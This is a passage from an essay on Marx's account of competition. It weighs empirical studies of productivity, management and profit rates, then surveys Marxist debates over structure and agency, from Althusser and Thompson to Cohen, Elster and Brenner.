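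A law that binds all owners protects each one's position among his rivals, but not necessarily his profit. E. F. Sanderson, a Sheffield steelmaker, told a government commission that replacing boys with men at night would probably cost too little to raise the price of steel, so the manufacturers would have to bear the cost. An owner in his position has reason to oppose the law even if he knows every British competitor will obey it.

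A manufacturer may also have competitors abroad. In 1848 mill-owners defended relays as the only way to preserve Britain's industrial supremacy under the ten-hour law. The radical journalist William Cobbett had already mocked this kind of argument. In a remark quoted by The Peel Web, he said that if it was right, England's manufacturing supremacy rested on 30,000 little girls and would vanish if they worked two hours a day less. But ridicule does not answer the argument, because no parliament can bind states as Parliament bound the mills, so each government may hesitate to shorten hours before the others do.

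Many governments did limit working hours. France adopted a twelve-hour limit for all workshops after the revolution of 1848, and Austria and some Swiss cantons restricted children's hours. In his preface to Hutchins and Harrison's *A History of Factory Legislation* (1903), the social reformer Sidney Webb wrote that factory laws covered a larger area than public libraries or savings banks. Competition between countries evidently did not prevent such laws, perhaps because tariffs and transport costs gave employers some protection from foreign rivals but not from a mill in the next town. Foreign competition may still have kept the limits loose. Zürich let children over ten work twelve hours a day when English textile mills could employ them for only six and a half.

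In 1866 a workers' congress in Baltimore and the International Working Men's Association, meeting in Geneva, both called for a legal eight-hour day. If several countries adopted the same limit together, employers in each would have less to fear from competitors in the others, though nobody could fine a government that later abandoned the limit.

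## How tightly competition binds real firms

In Marx's example from chapter 12, a firm that keeps the old method spends 11d on each article while its rival spends 8½d, and it must soon copy the rival or close. If this happened quickly in every trade, firms making the same product would have similar costs. Economists have tested this with records from individual factories. According to Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, productivity differs widely even within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries. On average, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much as one at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. If both paid the same for those inputs, each article would cost the weaker plant nearly twice as much, a much wider gap than in Marx's example.

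### How laggards survive

Some of this gap may come from the way economists measure output. Few surveys record how many units a plant makes, so researchers usually use revenue instead, and a plant that can charge more for a well-known brand looks more productive. But Syverson notes that where researchers can count physical output, productivity differs even more between plants, because efficient plants tend to charge less.

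The gaps also last. A plant typically keeps about 60–80% of its lead or lag from one year to the next, and at that pace 8–33% of it would remain after five years. Part of the apparent catching up is random error in the data that disappears by the next survey, but leads do seem to shrink, as Marx expected them to when rivals copy a method. An industry can stay unequal because new leads open while old ones close, so a wide spread in any one year does not refute his account. But copying has limits. In one study that Syverson describes, plants caught up faster with the best plant in their own country than with the best in the world, and those far enough behind the world leader did not gain on it.

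Hsieh and Klenow (2008), in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, asked whether capital and labour move to the plants that make the best use of them. In their model, a more productive plant expands and, like Marx's innovator, charges less to sell more. This should continue until a given outlay on capital and labour brings in the same revenue at every plant in the industry. Something must be stopping a plant from growing if it earns much more than that, or sheltering it if it earns much less.

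Hsieh and Klenow found that a plant at the 90th percentile earned 3.3 times as much per unit of capital and labour as one at the 10th percentile in the United States in 1997, 4.9 times as much in China in 2005, and 5.0 times as much in India in 1994. They deduct the cost of materials from output, which helps explain why their American gap is wider than Syverson's. If China and India had reduced their gaps to the American level, the same capital and labour would have produced 30–50% more in Chinese manufacturing and 40–60% more in Indian.

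Governments caused some of this slack. Chinese state-owned plants earned about 40% less from their inputs than private domestic ones, as we would expect if subsidies kept them open. Their share of all plants fell from 29% in 1998 to 8% in 2005. In India, licences had made it hard for plants to expand as they became more efficient. After the government abolished many of them in 1991, revenue gaps between fast-improving plants and others narrowed. Unlike the Factory Acts, which relieved the pressure on all mill-owners at once, subsidies and licences protect particular firms from their rivals.

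Syverson reports that productive plants are more likely to survive in almost every country and industry that economists have studied, so competition does eliminate less productive plants, though it seems to do so slowly. Hsieh and Klenow estimate that a plant that earned half as much from its inputs as another was only about 0.8 percentage points more likely to close in the United States and China, and 1.3 points more likely in India. Errors in the data probably hide part of the effect.

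Such errors may also distort comparisons between countries. Rotemberg and White (2021), in *Plant-to-Table(s and Figures)*, compared the cleaned American census data that most researchers use with the plants' original reports. In the cleaned data, American industry appeared to allocate its resources about five times as efficiently in 2002 and 2007 as it did in the original reports, and fifty times as efficiently in 2012. Hsieh and Klenow studied earlier years, but these results suggest that some of America's measured advantage comes from how its statisticians correct the reports.

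### Concrete, shops and iron ore

Syverson describes several industries in which competition clearly mattered, though in different ways. Ready-mixed concrete is expensive to transport, so a plant competes mainly with others nearby. Where there is a lot of construction, customers have many plants to choose from, and an inefficient one cannot charge enough to cover its costs. The least productive plants in these areas are more productive than their counterparts elsewhere, and productivity varies less between plants, as one would expect if competition had eliminated the worst. In American retailing, almost all growth in productivity came from national chains opening stores as less efficient single-store firms closed.

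Existing iron ore firms in the United States changed how they worked when they faced foreign competition. For decades, high transport costs kept foreign ore out of the Great Lakes region, and American mines produced about two tons per hour of work. By 1980, Brazilian ore cost no more there than ore from Minnesota. The mines then negotiated looser work rules, which let managers move workers between tasks and shed those they no longer needed. By 1985, the mines produced four tons per hour of work.

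The mines' owners presumably wanted profit before 1980 too, yet they did not make large savings until a rival threatened them. This supports Mandel's view that competition causes capital's drive rather than only enforcing it, at least for cutting costs. It is weaker evidence about accumulation, because the mines raised their output per hour mainly by changing how people worked.

Syverson also cites an explanation for why firms sheltered from competition delay adopting new methods. A new method usually disrupts production at first, and a firm that earns a high profit on each unit loses more by interrupting its output. A monopolist may therefore reject a method that a firm with low margins would adopt, even if both care only about money.

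### Badly managed firms

Bloom and Van Reenen (2007), in *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices across Firms and Countries*, looked for slack in how firms are run. Their team interviewed managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, and scored 18 practices from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Second interviews with other managers at 64 of the firms gave similar scores. American firms averaged 3.32 and British ones 3.04, but more than half the variation was between firms in the same country and industry. Many firms scored 2 or less, meaning they hardly monitored production and had poor targets and incentives.

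In Bloom and Van Reenen's survey, firms scored higher for management if they faced more imports, reported more competitors or were in low-profit industries. Bloom and Van Reenen could not establish whether competition improved management or removed bad managers. Managers with more competitors did not clearly work longer hours, and the evidence that competition narrowed the spread of scores was weak. Badly managed firms were more likely to go bankrupt in the year after the survey, but only eight firms did so.

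Badly managed firms can survive while missing out on large profits. PEDL (2017), a research programme on private enterprise in poorer countries, describes an experiment in which consultants introduced better practices at randomly chosen firms. The advice cost about $250,000 per firm and raised a typical firm's profit by $325,000 in the first year. These firms could have earned back the cost within a year, but competition had not made them try. As in Alchian's race, they may have survived because their rivals were not trying hard either.

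Management also varies within firms. In *What Drives Differences in Management?* (2017), Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues surveyed 32,000 American plants and found that 40% of the variation in management was between plants of the same firm. Competitive pressure on a firm evidently does not force each of its plants to adopt the best practice. Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the spread in productivity to management, while Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen attribute about 30% to it.

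### Do profit rates even out across industries?

Marx also expected competition to even out profit rates between trades, as capital moves from one to another. Firms within a trade can still earn different rates. If all shirts sell at the same price, makers with lower costs will earn more, even when the shirt trade as a whole earns the average rate.

Shaikh adds that the rates on old factories need not even out, since an owner cannot easily turn a steelworks into a brewery. An investor deciding where to build wants to know what a new factory would earn. Shaikh (2011), in *Competition and Industrial Rates of Return*, calls the capital that matters here regulating capital, meaning capital that uses the cheapest method other investors can reproduce. No statistics report its profits separately, so he approximates them:

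incremental rate of profit = (this year's profit − last year's profit) ÷ last year's investment.

The formula assumes that older factories earn the same as they did last year. Suppose an industry earned £100 million last year and invested £50 million, which now yields £5 million, a true return of 10%. If a boom raises profits on the old factories by 10%, the formula gives £15 million ÷ £50 million, or 30%. If a slump lowers them by 10%, it gives −10%. The measure therefore swings widely with the business cycle even when the return on new factories stays the same.

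Shaikh (1995), in *The Stock Market and the Corporate Sector*, found that the incremental profit rate for American corporations as a whole closely tracks the return on shares, which he attributes to capital moving between the corporate sector and the stock market. Comparisons between industries test his theory more directly. Kemp-Benedict (2023), in *A test of "turbulent arbitrage"*, used Shaikh's figures for American industries from 1988 to 2005 and found no statistically significant difference in the distribution of incremental rates for most pairs of industries. The main exceptions were real estate, mining other than oil, waste, food service and broadcasting. Average profit rates, which include old capital, differed clearly and persistently between industries.

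Kemp-Benedict takes this as support for Shaikh, but the test can easily miss a difference. With only 18 yearly figures for each industry, it would detect a difference if one industry earned less than 10% in 13 years and another did so in four, but not if the second did so in five. Average rates fluctuate much less, so the test can more easily tell industries apart by them. The contrast he found may partly reflect how noisy the incremental rate is.

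Vaona (2010), in *An empirical investigation on the gravitation and convergence of industry return rates*, applied a stricter test to 17 industries in several rich countries, asking whether each industry's deviation from the average eventually disappeared. Average profit rates failed this test in all four countries he examined. Incremental rates failed in six of seven countries, all but West Germany. Within manufacturing alone, incremental rates failed in only two, Austria and the United States.

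Later results are more favourable to Shaikh. Tescari and Vaona, in *Regulating Rates of Return do Gravitate in US Manufacturing!*, improved the measure by allowing for depreciation, unused capacity and the wages of people working with older equipment. They found that returns in American manufacturing moved around a common level. *Further Econometric Evidence on the Gravitation and Convergence of Industrial Rates* also reports some support across rich countries, and more within manufacturing, perhaps because capital moves more easily between factories than between industries as different as farming and broadcasting.

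Comparisons that include old capital give weaker evidence that competition equalizes profit rates. *Profit rate dynamics in US manufacturing* finds some convergence between 1987 and 2015, but attributes it to two industries that lost unusually high profits. Little capital flowed from weaker industries to stronger ones, and profit rates did not cluster around a standard level. *Profit Rate Convergence in the European Economic Area* (Trofimov 2024) finds no general convergence across countries in most sectors between 1995 and 2019, only groups of countries that converged on different levels. These calculations also depend on how statisticians value old machinery, and *The enterprise rate of profit in key US sectors 1994–2020* (Jefferies 2025) disputes the standard American valuations.

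Some firms earn more than their rivals for decades. Vaona describes a study of 85 American companies that survived from 1950 to 1999, which found that competition had not eroded the differences in their profits. In another study, 60% of the British companies sampled had lasting advantages or disadvantages. Samples of survivors exaggerate how safe a typical owner is, because they leave out the firms that competition ruined. But the people who run firms with lasting high profits have room to spend the extra money on things that competition does not require.

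### Have markups risen because competition weakened?

Even if competition once bound firms tightly, it may do so less now. In *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (2020), Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated the markups of publicly traded American companies. A markup is the ratio of a product's price to its marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. They found that the average rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016, which would raise the price of a product with a marginal cost of £1 from £1.21 to £1.61. The median hardly changed. Markups rose mainly among firms that already had high ones, and these firms also gained a larger share of sales.

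Company accounts do not report marginal cost, so De Loecker and his co-authors used an indirect formula:

markup = output elasticity ÷ share of revenue.

The elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when a firm uses 1% more of an input it can easily adjust. The share is the fraction of its revenue that the firm spends on that input. With an elasticity of 0.85, a firm that spends 70p of every pound of sales on the input has a markup of 0.85 ÷ 0.70 = 1.21. If it spends 53p, the markup is 1.60.

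The result therefore depends on which costs count as adjustable. James Traina (2018) objected that the estimates left out marketing and management, which had become a larger part of firms' costs. When he included them, most of the rise disappeared. Steve Bond and colleagues (2021) made a more basic criticism in *Some Unpleasant Markup Arithmetic*. The formula requires a measure of how much physical output rises when a firm uses more of an input, but most accounts record only revenue. A firm with market power must lower its price to sell more, so its revenue rises by less than its output. If economists use revenue instead of output, this difference exactly cancels the markup they are trying to measure.

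Higher markups could also result from stronger competition. In Marx's example, an article made by the old method costs 11d and sells for 12d, a markup of 1.09. The innovator makes it for 8½d and sells it for 10d, a markup of 1.18. If his lower price takes customers from his rivals, the average markup in the trade rises. Once everyone has switched to the new method and the price has fallen to 9d, the markup drops to 1.06. On Marx's account, then, leading firms should have high markups for a while. Those markups become evidence of weak competition if they last for many years and nobody copies the leaders.

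Investment bears more directly on accumulation. In *Declining Competition and Investment in the U.S.* (2017), Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon compared firms' investment with their Tobin's Q, the ratio of market value to the cost of replacing assets. A high ratio suggests that new investment would be profitable. They found that American firms had invested less since the early 2000s than their Q predicted, and attributed part of the shortfall to weaker competition. In manufacturing, leading firms that faced more competition from China invested and innovated more.

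One would expect this if competition causes accumulation. But the finding about China concerns leading firms, and a weaker firm may see no point in investing against a rival it cannot match. Another explanation for part of the shortfall, from Nicolas Crouzet and Janice Eberly, is that firms now put more money into software, brands and other intangible assets, some of which the usual investment figures omit.

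### Changing the person in charge

Large American firms behave differently depending on who runs them, which suggests that competition does not determine everything they do. *Managing with Style* (2003), by Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar, followed about 500 top managers who moved between such firms. Some consistently invested or borrowed more than others as they moved, and these differences were related to how well their firms performed.

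Firms choose their managers, though, and a board that has decided to expand may hire someone known for expansion. Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, therefore looked at chief executives who left because of death, illness or ordinary retirement. Firms' policies changed no more than usual after these departures, but they did change after boards dismissed someone. This suggests that boards had chosen managers for at least some of what looked like their personal style. Marx could easily accept this result, since the owners would be deciding what they needed done and finding someone to do it.

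Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon (2020) avoided the problem of selection in *Do CEOs Matter?* by studying Danish chief executives who went into hospital, since the firm keeps the same chief executive but has to do without him for a time. Profitability and investment suffered, while illness among other senior managers had no similar effect. This shows that a chief executive does something valuable, but not that another competent person would do it differently.

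In *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing* (2022), Daron Acemoglu, Alex He and Daniel le Maire give stronger evidence that managers are not interchangeable. They compared firms in the United States and Denmark before and after a manager with a business degree took over. Within five years, wages had fallen by 6% in the United States and 3% in Denmark compared with similar firms. Output, investment and employment grew no faster than before. When demand for a firm's exports rose, only managers without business degrees shared the extra profit with their workers.

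"Eclipse of Rent-Sharing" reports similar wage declines when business-educated managers replaced managers who had died or retired, so boards that wanted lower wages and chose managers who would cut them are unlikely to explain the whole result. If competition had forced firms to pay the lower wage, the earlier managers could not have kept paying the higher one. Like Marx's innovator with his 3s a day, they had some profit they could give up. A Marxist could answer that business schools teach managers to behave more like capital personified. That may well be true, but then education explains part of what Marx attributed to the capitalist's position.

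Bloom and Van Reenen's survey gives another reason to doubt that anyone in the same position would do the same. Family firms whose chief executive inherited the post as the eldest son were very badly managed on average, while those that chose a chief executive from the whole family were managed no worse than other firms. Weak competition and inheritance by eldest sons together accounted for about half of the worst-managed firms. Bloom and Van Reenen suggest that some families accept a lower return because they enjoy running the business.

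### Monopoly capital and the limits of slack

The American Marxists Paul Baran and Paul Sweezy argued in *Monopoly Capital* (1966) that giant corporations had changed how competition works. When a few large firms dominate an industry, each knows that the others would match a price cut, so they avoid cutting prices and compete through advertising and new products. They still try to lower their costs, and since prices do not fall with costs, profits rise. The corporations then run out of profitable ways to invest these profits. Baran and Sweezy therefore expected stagnation, which waste and military spending could only delay.

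Marx's chapter 12 example can be adapted to show what happens when firms don't compete on price. Suppose both firms adopt the new method but keep the price at 1s, sell 12 articles each and halve their workforce. Each earns 3s 6d a day instead of 1s. A firm that instead sold 24 articles at 10d would earn only 3s. The owners keep the gain that went to customers in Marx's version, and a firm that kept the old method would still earn 1s a day, which is less than its rival but not a loss.

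Shaikh rejects this account because he thinks it rests on the wrong idea of competition. Economists who expect competition to produce many small firms with no power over prices will see monopoly wherever they find large firms and unequal profits. In Shaikh's theory, large firms set prices and try to take business from one another, and their profits differ because their equipment differs in age and quality. A firm can dominate its market and still be vulnerable to a producer with lower costs.

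Some of the evidence on profits favours Shaikh. *Classical competition and regulating capital* (Tsoulfidis and Tsaliki 2011) finds no direct relationship between concentration and profitability in 91 Greek manufacturing industries. *Profit rate dynamics in US manufacturing* supports a similar conclusion from the distribution of profit rates. If market power were the main cause of unequal profits, some industries would earn far more than the normal rate and none would fall equally far below it, but the actual distribution was roughly symmetrical. The same study also found that little capital moved between industries, which is awkward for Shaikh too, since he relies on such movements to bring returns together.

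The iron-ore mines fit neither Shaikh's theory nor Baran and Sweezy's perfectly. Shaikh can argue that the Brazilian producers showed how fragile the mines' shelter from competition was, but that shelter had lasted for decades. Baran and Sweezy expected large, sheltered firms to keep cutting costs, and the mines had hardly done so. Gutiérrez and Philippon's evidence of weak investment fits *Monopoly Capital* better, if market power was the cause.

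Marxists can also reply that the laws of competition are tendencies, which can be real even when other forces offset them. A firm that lags behind its rivals may survive for ten years and still be losing ground. This reply is fair, but Marxists can use it to excuse any result unless they also say how much slack to expect and for how long. Vaona remarks that even 20 to 50 years may be too short a period for the data to show profit rates equalising. If so, the tendency may be real but too slow to put much pressure on an owner who will retire in twenty years.

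The claim is easier to test when exposure to rivals changes. It would have counted against Marx if the mines had kept producing two tons an hour after Brazilian ore arrived and had lost no customers. So would a finding that inefficient concrete plants do as well in crowded markets as in isolated ones. The evidence against his claim about accumulation would be firms in open trades that pay out most of their profits for decades, invest much less than their rivals and still keep their market share. Most of the studies of productivity and profit rates do not record what owners withdrew from their firms, so they are a better test of Marx's claim that competition spreads cheaper methods than of his claim that an owner must keep enlarging his capital to preserve it.

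## The Marxist dispute over structure and human choice

Owners and managers have more room for choice than Marx's examples suggest, and they use it in different ways. Marxists have disagreed since the 1960s about how much this matters. One side holds that a theory of capitalism should explain people's conduct by their place in the economy. The other side calls such a theory determinist and objects that it leaves out the people who make history.

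The word "determinism" covers three distinct theses. The weakest is that a person's economic position limits his options, as when an owner with thin margins cannot double his workers' wages and stay in business. A stronger thesis is that a person's position predicts how he will typically act, so that most owners will adopt a method that lowers their costs. The strongest is that outcomes are inevitable, such as the rise of capitalism or its eventual collapse.

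One can accept any of these theses without accepting a stronger one. An owner with limited options may still have several, and we cannot predict from his position alone which he will take. Even when owners' conduct is predictable, the outcome need not be inevitable. An observer in 1830 could have predicted that most mill-owners would run long hours for as long as the law let them, but not when Parliament would change the law.

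### People as bearers of economic relations

In *Reading Capital* (1968), which grew out of a 1965 seminar in Paris, the French philosophers Althusser and Balibar made the most uncompromising case for structure. Althusser begins with what production requires: workers, land, tools and, in class societies, owners who do not work. Economic systems differ in how they combine these. A serf has his own plot and tools but owes his lord labour or rent, while a wage worker has neither land nor tools.

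Nobody can tell what makes a man a capitalist by studying only the man. Near the end of the first volume of *Capital*, Marx gives the example of a Mr Peel, who took £50,000 worth of provisions and equipment to Western Australia, along with 3,000 working people. Land was easy to get there, so his workers left him without even a servant to make his bed. Peel had the same character and property as in England, but he was no longer a capitalist.

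Althusser concludes that the relations of production fix the places and functions in an economy, and that people are "never anything more than the occupants of these places". He refuses to call them human relations, because they connect people with land and machines as well as with one another, and because they depend on law and the state. He writes that if production has any true subjects, they are the relations themselves, though he adds that a relation cannot be a subject.

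Althusser also needed a new account of causation. In his structural causality, a structure exists only in its effects. This differs from mechanical causation, in which one thing acts on another from outside, as one billiard ball moves another. It also differs from the kind he finds in Leibniz and Hegel, in which a whole has an inner essence that shows itself in every part. Competition in the shirt trade can illustrate the idea. Each shirtmaker feels competition as an outside force, but it consists entirely of the buying, selling and hiring that shirtmakers and their customers do.

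Althusser shows convincingly that positions come before the people who fill them, but not that a position determines what its occupant does. He says people are nothing more than occupants in so far as they support the functions of their positions, a qualification much like Marx's "as a capitalist." This qualification makes the claim almost true by definition, but without it the claim conflicts with cases like Robert Owen's at New Lanark.

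Althusser's defenders deny that he thought history had a fixed course. Viewpoint Magazine, drawing on the scholar Warren Montag, argues that he wanted to understand history's "determinate disorder", meaning conflicts among forces that cannot be reduced to a single pattern. His earlier essays support this reading, since in them he attributed the Russian revolution of 1917 to an unusual build-up of separate conflicts and insisted that economic conflict never acts alone. He therefore seems to have rejected inevitability while making strong claims about how people's positions shape their conduct.

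### Thompson's objection and Anderson's answer

In *The Poverty of Theory*, the English historian E. P. Thompson (1978) attacked Althusser for turning men and women into carriers of structures. Thompson, who had written a celebrated history of the English working class, saw in Althusser's theory the same way of thinking that had let Stalin's officials treat people as categories.

Thompson first argues that Marx's preface does not support Althusser. He thinks Marx was being ironic when he called capitalists personifications, because employers themselves liked to excuse their conduct by saying that they merely carried out economic laws. This is hard to accept, because Marx used the same idea in drafts he never published, where he had no reason to mock employers.

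His other arguments are better. He imagines a woman who works in a clothing factory and is also a shop steward, a wife, a mother, another man's mistress, the treasurer of her local Labour Party and a second violin in an amateur orchestra. An economist may call her a bearer of productive relations and a demographer may say she has more children than the norm, and both are correct. But each has decided in advance which facts about her to consider, so neither can infer that the other facts make no difference.

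Thompson also compares society to a game. A stranger cannot understand football until he works out the rules, and the rules define what a goalkeeper is. But the goalkeeper plays the game, and nobody would say that he "is being gamed". The comparison shows how much the three theses differ. The rules limit what a goalkeeper may do, and anyone who knows them can predict that he will usually stay near his goal, but the rules do not determine the score.

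Thompson accepts that economic conditions determine what people do, but he takes "determine" to mean setting limits and exerting pressures, a definition he shares with the critic Raymond Williams. He argues that Marx's theory lacks an account of how the pressure works, and compares Marx with Darwin, who showed that species evolve but knew nothing of genetics. Thompson thinks the missing term is experience. People live through unemployment or a cut in piece rates, think about it in the light of what they already believe, and then act, sometimes together. Workers nearly always fight back somehow, if only by working slowly, and this changes the tendencies that Marx described. Thompson therefore rejects Marx's remark that these tendencies work "with iron necessity towards inevitable results".

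The historian Perry Anderson, who edited *New Left Review*, replied to Thompson in *Arguments Within English Marxism* (1980). According to *Notes on the Anderson-Thompson debates*, a reader's summary, he conceded that Althusser's theory of knowledge was circular and that Williams's definition of "determine" was the best one. But he thought Thompson used "agency" for very different things. Most people in history have pursued private aims, such as marrying or running a farm. Some have pursued public aims, such as winning a war, within a society they took for granted. Only in modern times have large movements tried to remake society itself. A mill-owner who buys a machine and a Chartist who demands the vote both make choices, but only the Chartist is trying to change the conditions under which people choose.

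Anderson also pointed out that people can draw the wrong lesson from experience. Two weavers who lose their work to the same machine may blame the owner, the machine or foreign cotton, and Thompson gives no reason why they should agree. A multitude of individual wills also does not explain why societies hold together and change in recognisable ways. Anderson held that the mode of production creates this order by placing people in classes before they decide anything.

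Dorothy Thompson, a historian and E. P. Thompson's wife, later wrote that his essay was much more a defence of history than an alternative theory, which seems right. Thompson and Anderson both thought that economic positions exert pressure, but neither offered a way to measure it. Thompson's account of experience is most useful for explaining collective action, such as the mass meetings of 1850 over working hours, and less useful for explaining how an owner responds when he can calculate that he is losing a shilling a day.

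### Does it matter who governs?

Marxists had a similar argument about the state. In *The State in Capitalist Society* (1969), the political scientist Ralph Miliband showed that ministers, judges and senior officials in Western countries came mostly from the same families, schools and clubs as leading businessmen. He thought this helped to explain why governments favoured business.

The Greek theorist Nicos Poulantzas reviewed Miliband's book in *New Left Review* later that year. He argued that the state serves capitalists because of its place in the system, and that businessmen hold government posts as an effect of this rather than the cause. He thought the state served capitalists best when they did not run it, since it could then overrule particular firms for the good of the class. He also objected to Miliband's chapter on managers, which discussed whether they cared about profit as much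 as owners do. Poulantzas thought motives had no bearing on a manager's class position.

Miliband answered in 1970 that this was "structural super-determinism". He argued that if the system alone determined what governments do, it would make no difference whether a country had a parliament or a fascist dictator. Poulantzas denied holding such a view. In his last reply, in 1976, he described the state as condensing a balance of power between classes, so that workers' struggles could change what it did. This answers Miliband's objection but makes it hard to predict whose interests a government will serve. The Factory Acts support Miliband on one point, because it mattered in 1847 that many members of Parliament were landowners with a grudge against manufacturers.

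Poulantzas never explained clearly how the system makes politicians serve capital when they do not want to. The American sociologist Fred Block suggested a mechanism in a 1977 essay, *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*, which Jacobin reprinted in 2020. Politicians and officials need economic growth because it brings in taxes and keeps voters content. Growth depends on private investment, and owners invest only if they expect a good return. Block calls this expectation business confidence.

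Suppose investors earn 8% after tax at home and could earn 7% abroad. A new government taxes profits more heavily, and the return at home falls to 6%. An investor who puts his next £100 abroad now earns £1 a year more than he would at home. He need not dislike the government or coordinate with anyone to make this choice. But when thousands of investors do the same, people lose their jobs, tax receipts fall, and ministers have a strong reason to drop the tax. Competition helps to enforce this result, since an investor who keeps his money at home out of loyalty falls behind those who invest abroad.

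Ministers can therefore be sincere socialists and still retreat. Jacobin's *The Ruling Class Doesn’t Rule — But It’s Got Veto Power* (2021) describes capitalists' influence as a veto, which they can use without governing or even organising. Block argues that this veto weakens during wars and deep depressions. In a war the government buys much of industry's output, and in a depression investment has already collapsed, so a reforming government has less to lose.

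A veto rules out some policies but leaves open the choice among the rest, so Block's mechanism supports only the thesis that positions limit options. The American sociologist Skocpol (1980) pressed this point in a study of Roosevelt's New Deal, arguing that Marxists of every school had given too little weight to parties and government departments as causes in their own right. Two governments facing the same slump can respond very differently if only one has experienced officials and a disciplined party.

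### Does competition select for accumulation?

Poulantzas's claim about the state is a functional explanation, which means that it explains something by its benefits. In *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), the Canadian philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that Marx's theory needs explanations of this kind and that they are respectable. Birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. The help comes after the bones, so it cannot have caused them. Cohen's solution is that the cause is a fact that held beforehand, namely that hollow bones would help. In general form, where E is the feature and F the benefit:

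if (E would bring about F), then E comes about.

Cohen thought one could have good evidence for such a law without knowing how it works. Naturalists before Darwin could see that animals' bodies suit their way of life, and they were right to think this was no coincidence.

The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster, in *Making Sense of Marx* (1985) and earlier essays, found this much too generous. Almost anything benefits somebody, and a benefit may be accidental or share a cause with what it appears to explain. On Elster's definition, a functional explanation must show that a pattern of behaviour benefits some group, that those who produce the benefit do not intend it, that the group does not recognise where it comes from, and that the benefit keeps the behaviour going. He complained that Marxists usually left out this last step, and he wanted them to explain social facts through the choices of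 individuals.

Marx's account of accumulation is a good case for testing both views. On Cohen's view, to say that capitalists reinvest their profits because competition selects for it is to say that firms come to reinvest in trades where reinvestment would keep them in business. One could check this by comparing trades. Owners should reinvest a lot where small firms have much higher costs, and less where firms of all sizes have similar costs. If the pattern held widely, Cohen would accept the explanation before anyone had worked out the mechanism. He discusses a similar example, in which firms grow because large-scale production is cheaper. Managers may see the advantage and expand on purpose, or firms that happened to expand may drive out the others.

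Elster would say that if an owner reinvests because he sees that his rivals will otherwise ruin him, his beliefs and wishes explain what he does, and a functional explanation adds nothing. In his view, a functional explanation helps only where competition eliminates firms whose owners failed to see the danger.

In a simple model of elimination, a trade has 100 firms, half of which reinvest. Each year 2% of the firms that reinvest close, compared with 10% of the others, and new firms replace them. If half of the new firms reinvest, the share of all firms that reinvest rises from 50% to about 83% and stops there, because each year's new owners have not learned from the failures. If new firms instead copy the existing mix, the share keeps rising towards 100%. Elster was right to ask about this link, since selection needs something like heredity to eliminate the firms that don't reinvest.

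Elimination also takes time. Suppose that failing to reinvest raised a firm's yearly risk of closing by 0.8 percentage points, Hsieh and Klenow's figure for inefficient American plants. If the same share of new firms as of existing firms reinvested, firms that reinvest would take about 275 years to go from half the industry to nine tenths of it. The comparison is rough, because Hsieh and Klenow measured plants' efficiency, not how much their owners reinvested, and because firms that reinvest also gain market share by growing. Still, elimination at anything like this pace is too slow to explain why most owners accumulate. If competition is the reason, most owners must either see the danger themselves or copy others who do.

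On this example, Elster has the better argument about mechanisms. Cohen can fairly reply that there is nothing to explain unless the pattern exists, and that Elster's preference for individual choices does not establish whether it does. The British Marxist Alex Callinicos looked for a position between Althusser's structuralism and the analytical Marxism of Cohen and Elster. According to Progress in Political Economy's description of his book, he accepts that people act on their beliefs and desires, and adds that their place in the economy gives them different powers to act.

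### How producers came to depend on the market

The American historian Robert Brenner asked in the 1970s how producers came to face ruin if they did not reinvest. Many historians had explained capitalism by the growth of trade, arguing that people took the chance to specialise and invest as towns expanded and obstacles to commerce disappeared. Brenner objected that this assumes the behaviour it should explain. Peasants who can live off their own land need not cut their costs. A lord who lives on his peasants' dues can usually gain more by taking a larger share from them, or by seizing a neighbour's estate, than by improving his fields. Brenner calls what people must do to keep their social position their "rules for reproduction". In his view, neither peasants nor lords had to accumulate capital to keep that position.

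Brenner supports this by comparing what happened after plague killed a large part of Europe's population in the fourteenth century and made peasants scarce everywhere. In much of eastern Europe, lords responded by forcing peasants into serfdom. In France, peasants gained secure, inheritable holdings. In England, they won their personal freedom, but lords kept control of most of the land and increasingly let it to tenants at market rents. The same fall in population had three different results, which he attributes to how well lords and peasants in each region could organise against each other.

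English tenants then had to compete for land. Suppose a tenant's farm yields £20 a year after other costs, and he pays £12 in rent and lives on £8. A neighbour with a better crop rotation could get £26 from the same land, so he can offer £16 in rent and still keep £10. To match that offer, the tenant would have to live on £4 or learn the new rotation. A French peasant with the same £20 yield and a fixed rent of £2 could keep £18 without improving his methods, because nobody could outbid him. Mr Peel's workers were even more secure, since they could get land without paying Peel rent.

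The historian Ellen Meiksins Wood described the difference as one between the market as an opportunity and the market as an imperative. On this view, the coercive laws of competition arose at a particular time and place, so they cannot follow from human nature or from trade as such. Spectre's *The Continuing Relevance of Marx's Capital* similarly argues that Marx could solve the problems of earlier economists only by treating capitalism as a social form with an origin and a possible end. Brenner denies that capitalism was inevitable but expects people to behave fairly predictably once they depend on the market.

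Brenner and Wood later disagreed about what this dependence involves. In a 2001 article, Brenner argued that Dutch farmers also became capitalists, because their drained peat land sank until it was too wet for grain. They had to buy bread, so they had to sell butter and cheese. Wood replied that needing to buy food does not by itself force anyone to produce as cheaply as his rivals. A farmer with plenty of customers and few competitors can charge what he needs to. If she is right, dependence on the market makes producers vulnerable to competition, but they feel the compulsion Marx described only when rivals with lower costs appear.

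### Do rules of reproduction bring determinism back?

Samuel Knafo and Benno Teschke belong to Political Marxism, the school that Brenner founded. In 2020 they argued in the journal *Historical Materialism* that the school had become more deterministic than its founders intended. Brenner explains the origin of capitalism by struggles whose results nobody could have predicted. But he derives people's conduct under capitalism from their dependence on the market, as if the struggles had stopped. Knafo and Teschke want historians to study what people did under market pressure at every stage, rather than deduce it from a rule.

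The English tenant shows why they have a point. He has to find another £4 or lose his farm. He could improve his crops, but he could also work longer hours, send his children into service, borrow, or join with other tenants to resist the increase. The market determines how much he must pay, but not how he gets the money. Historians who write that market dependence caused agricultural improvement leave out what most needs explaining, which is why tenants improved their crops instead of doing one of these other things.

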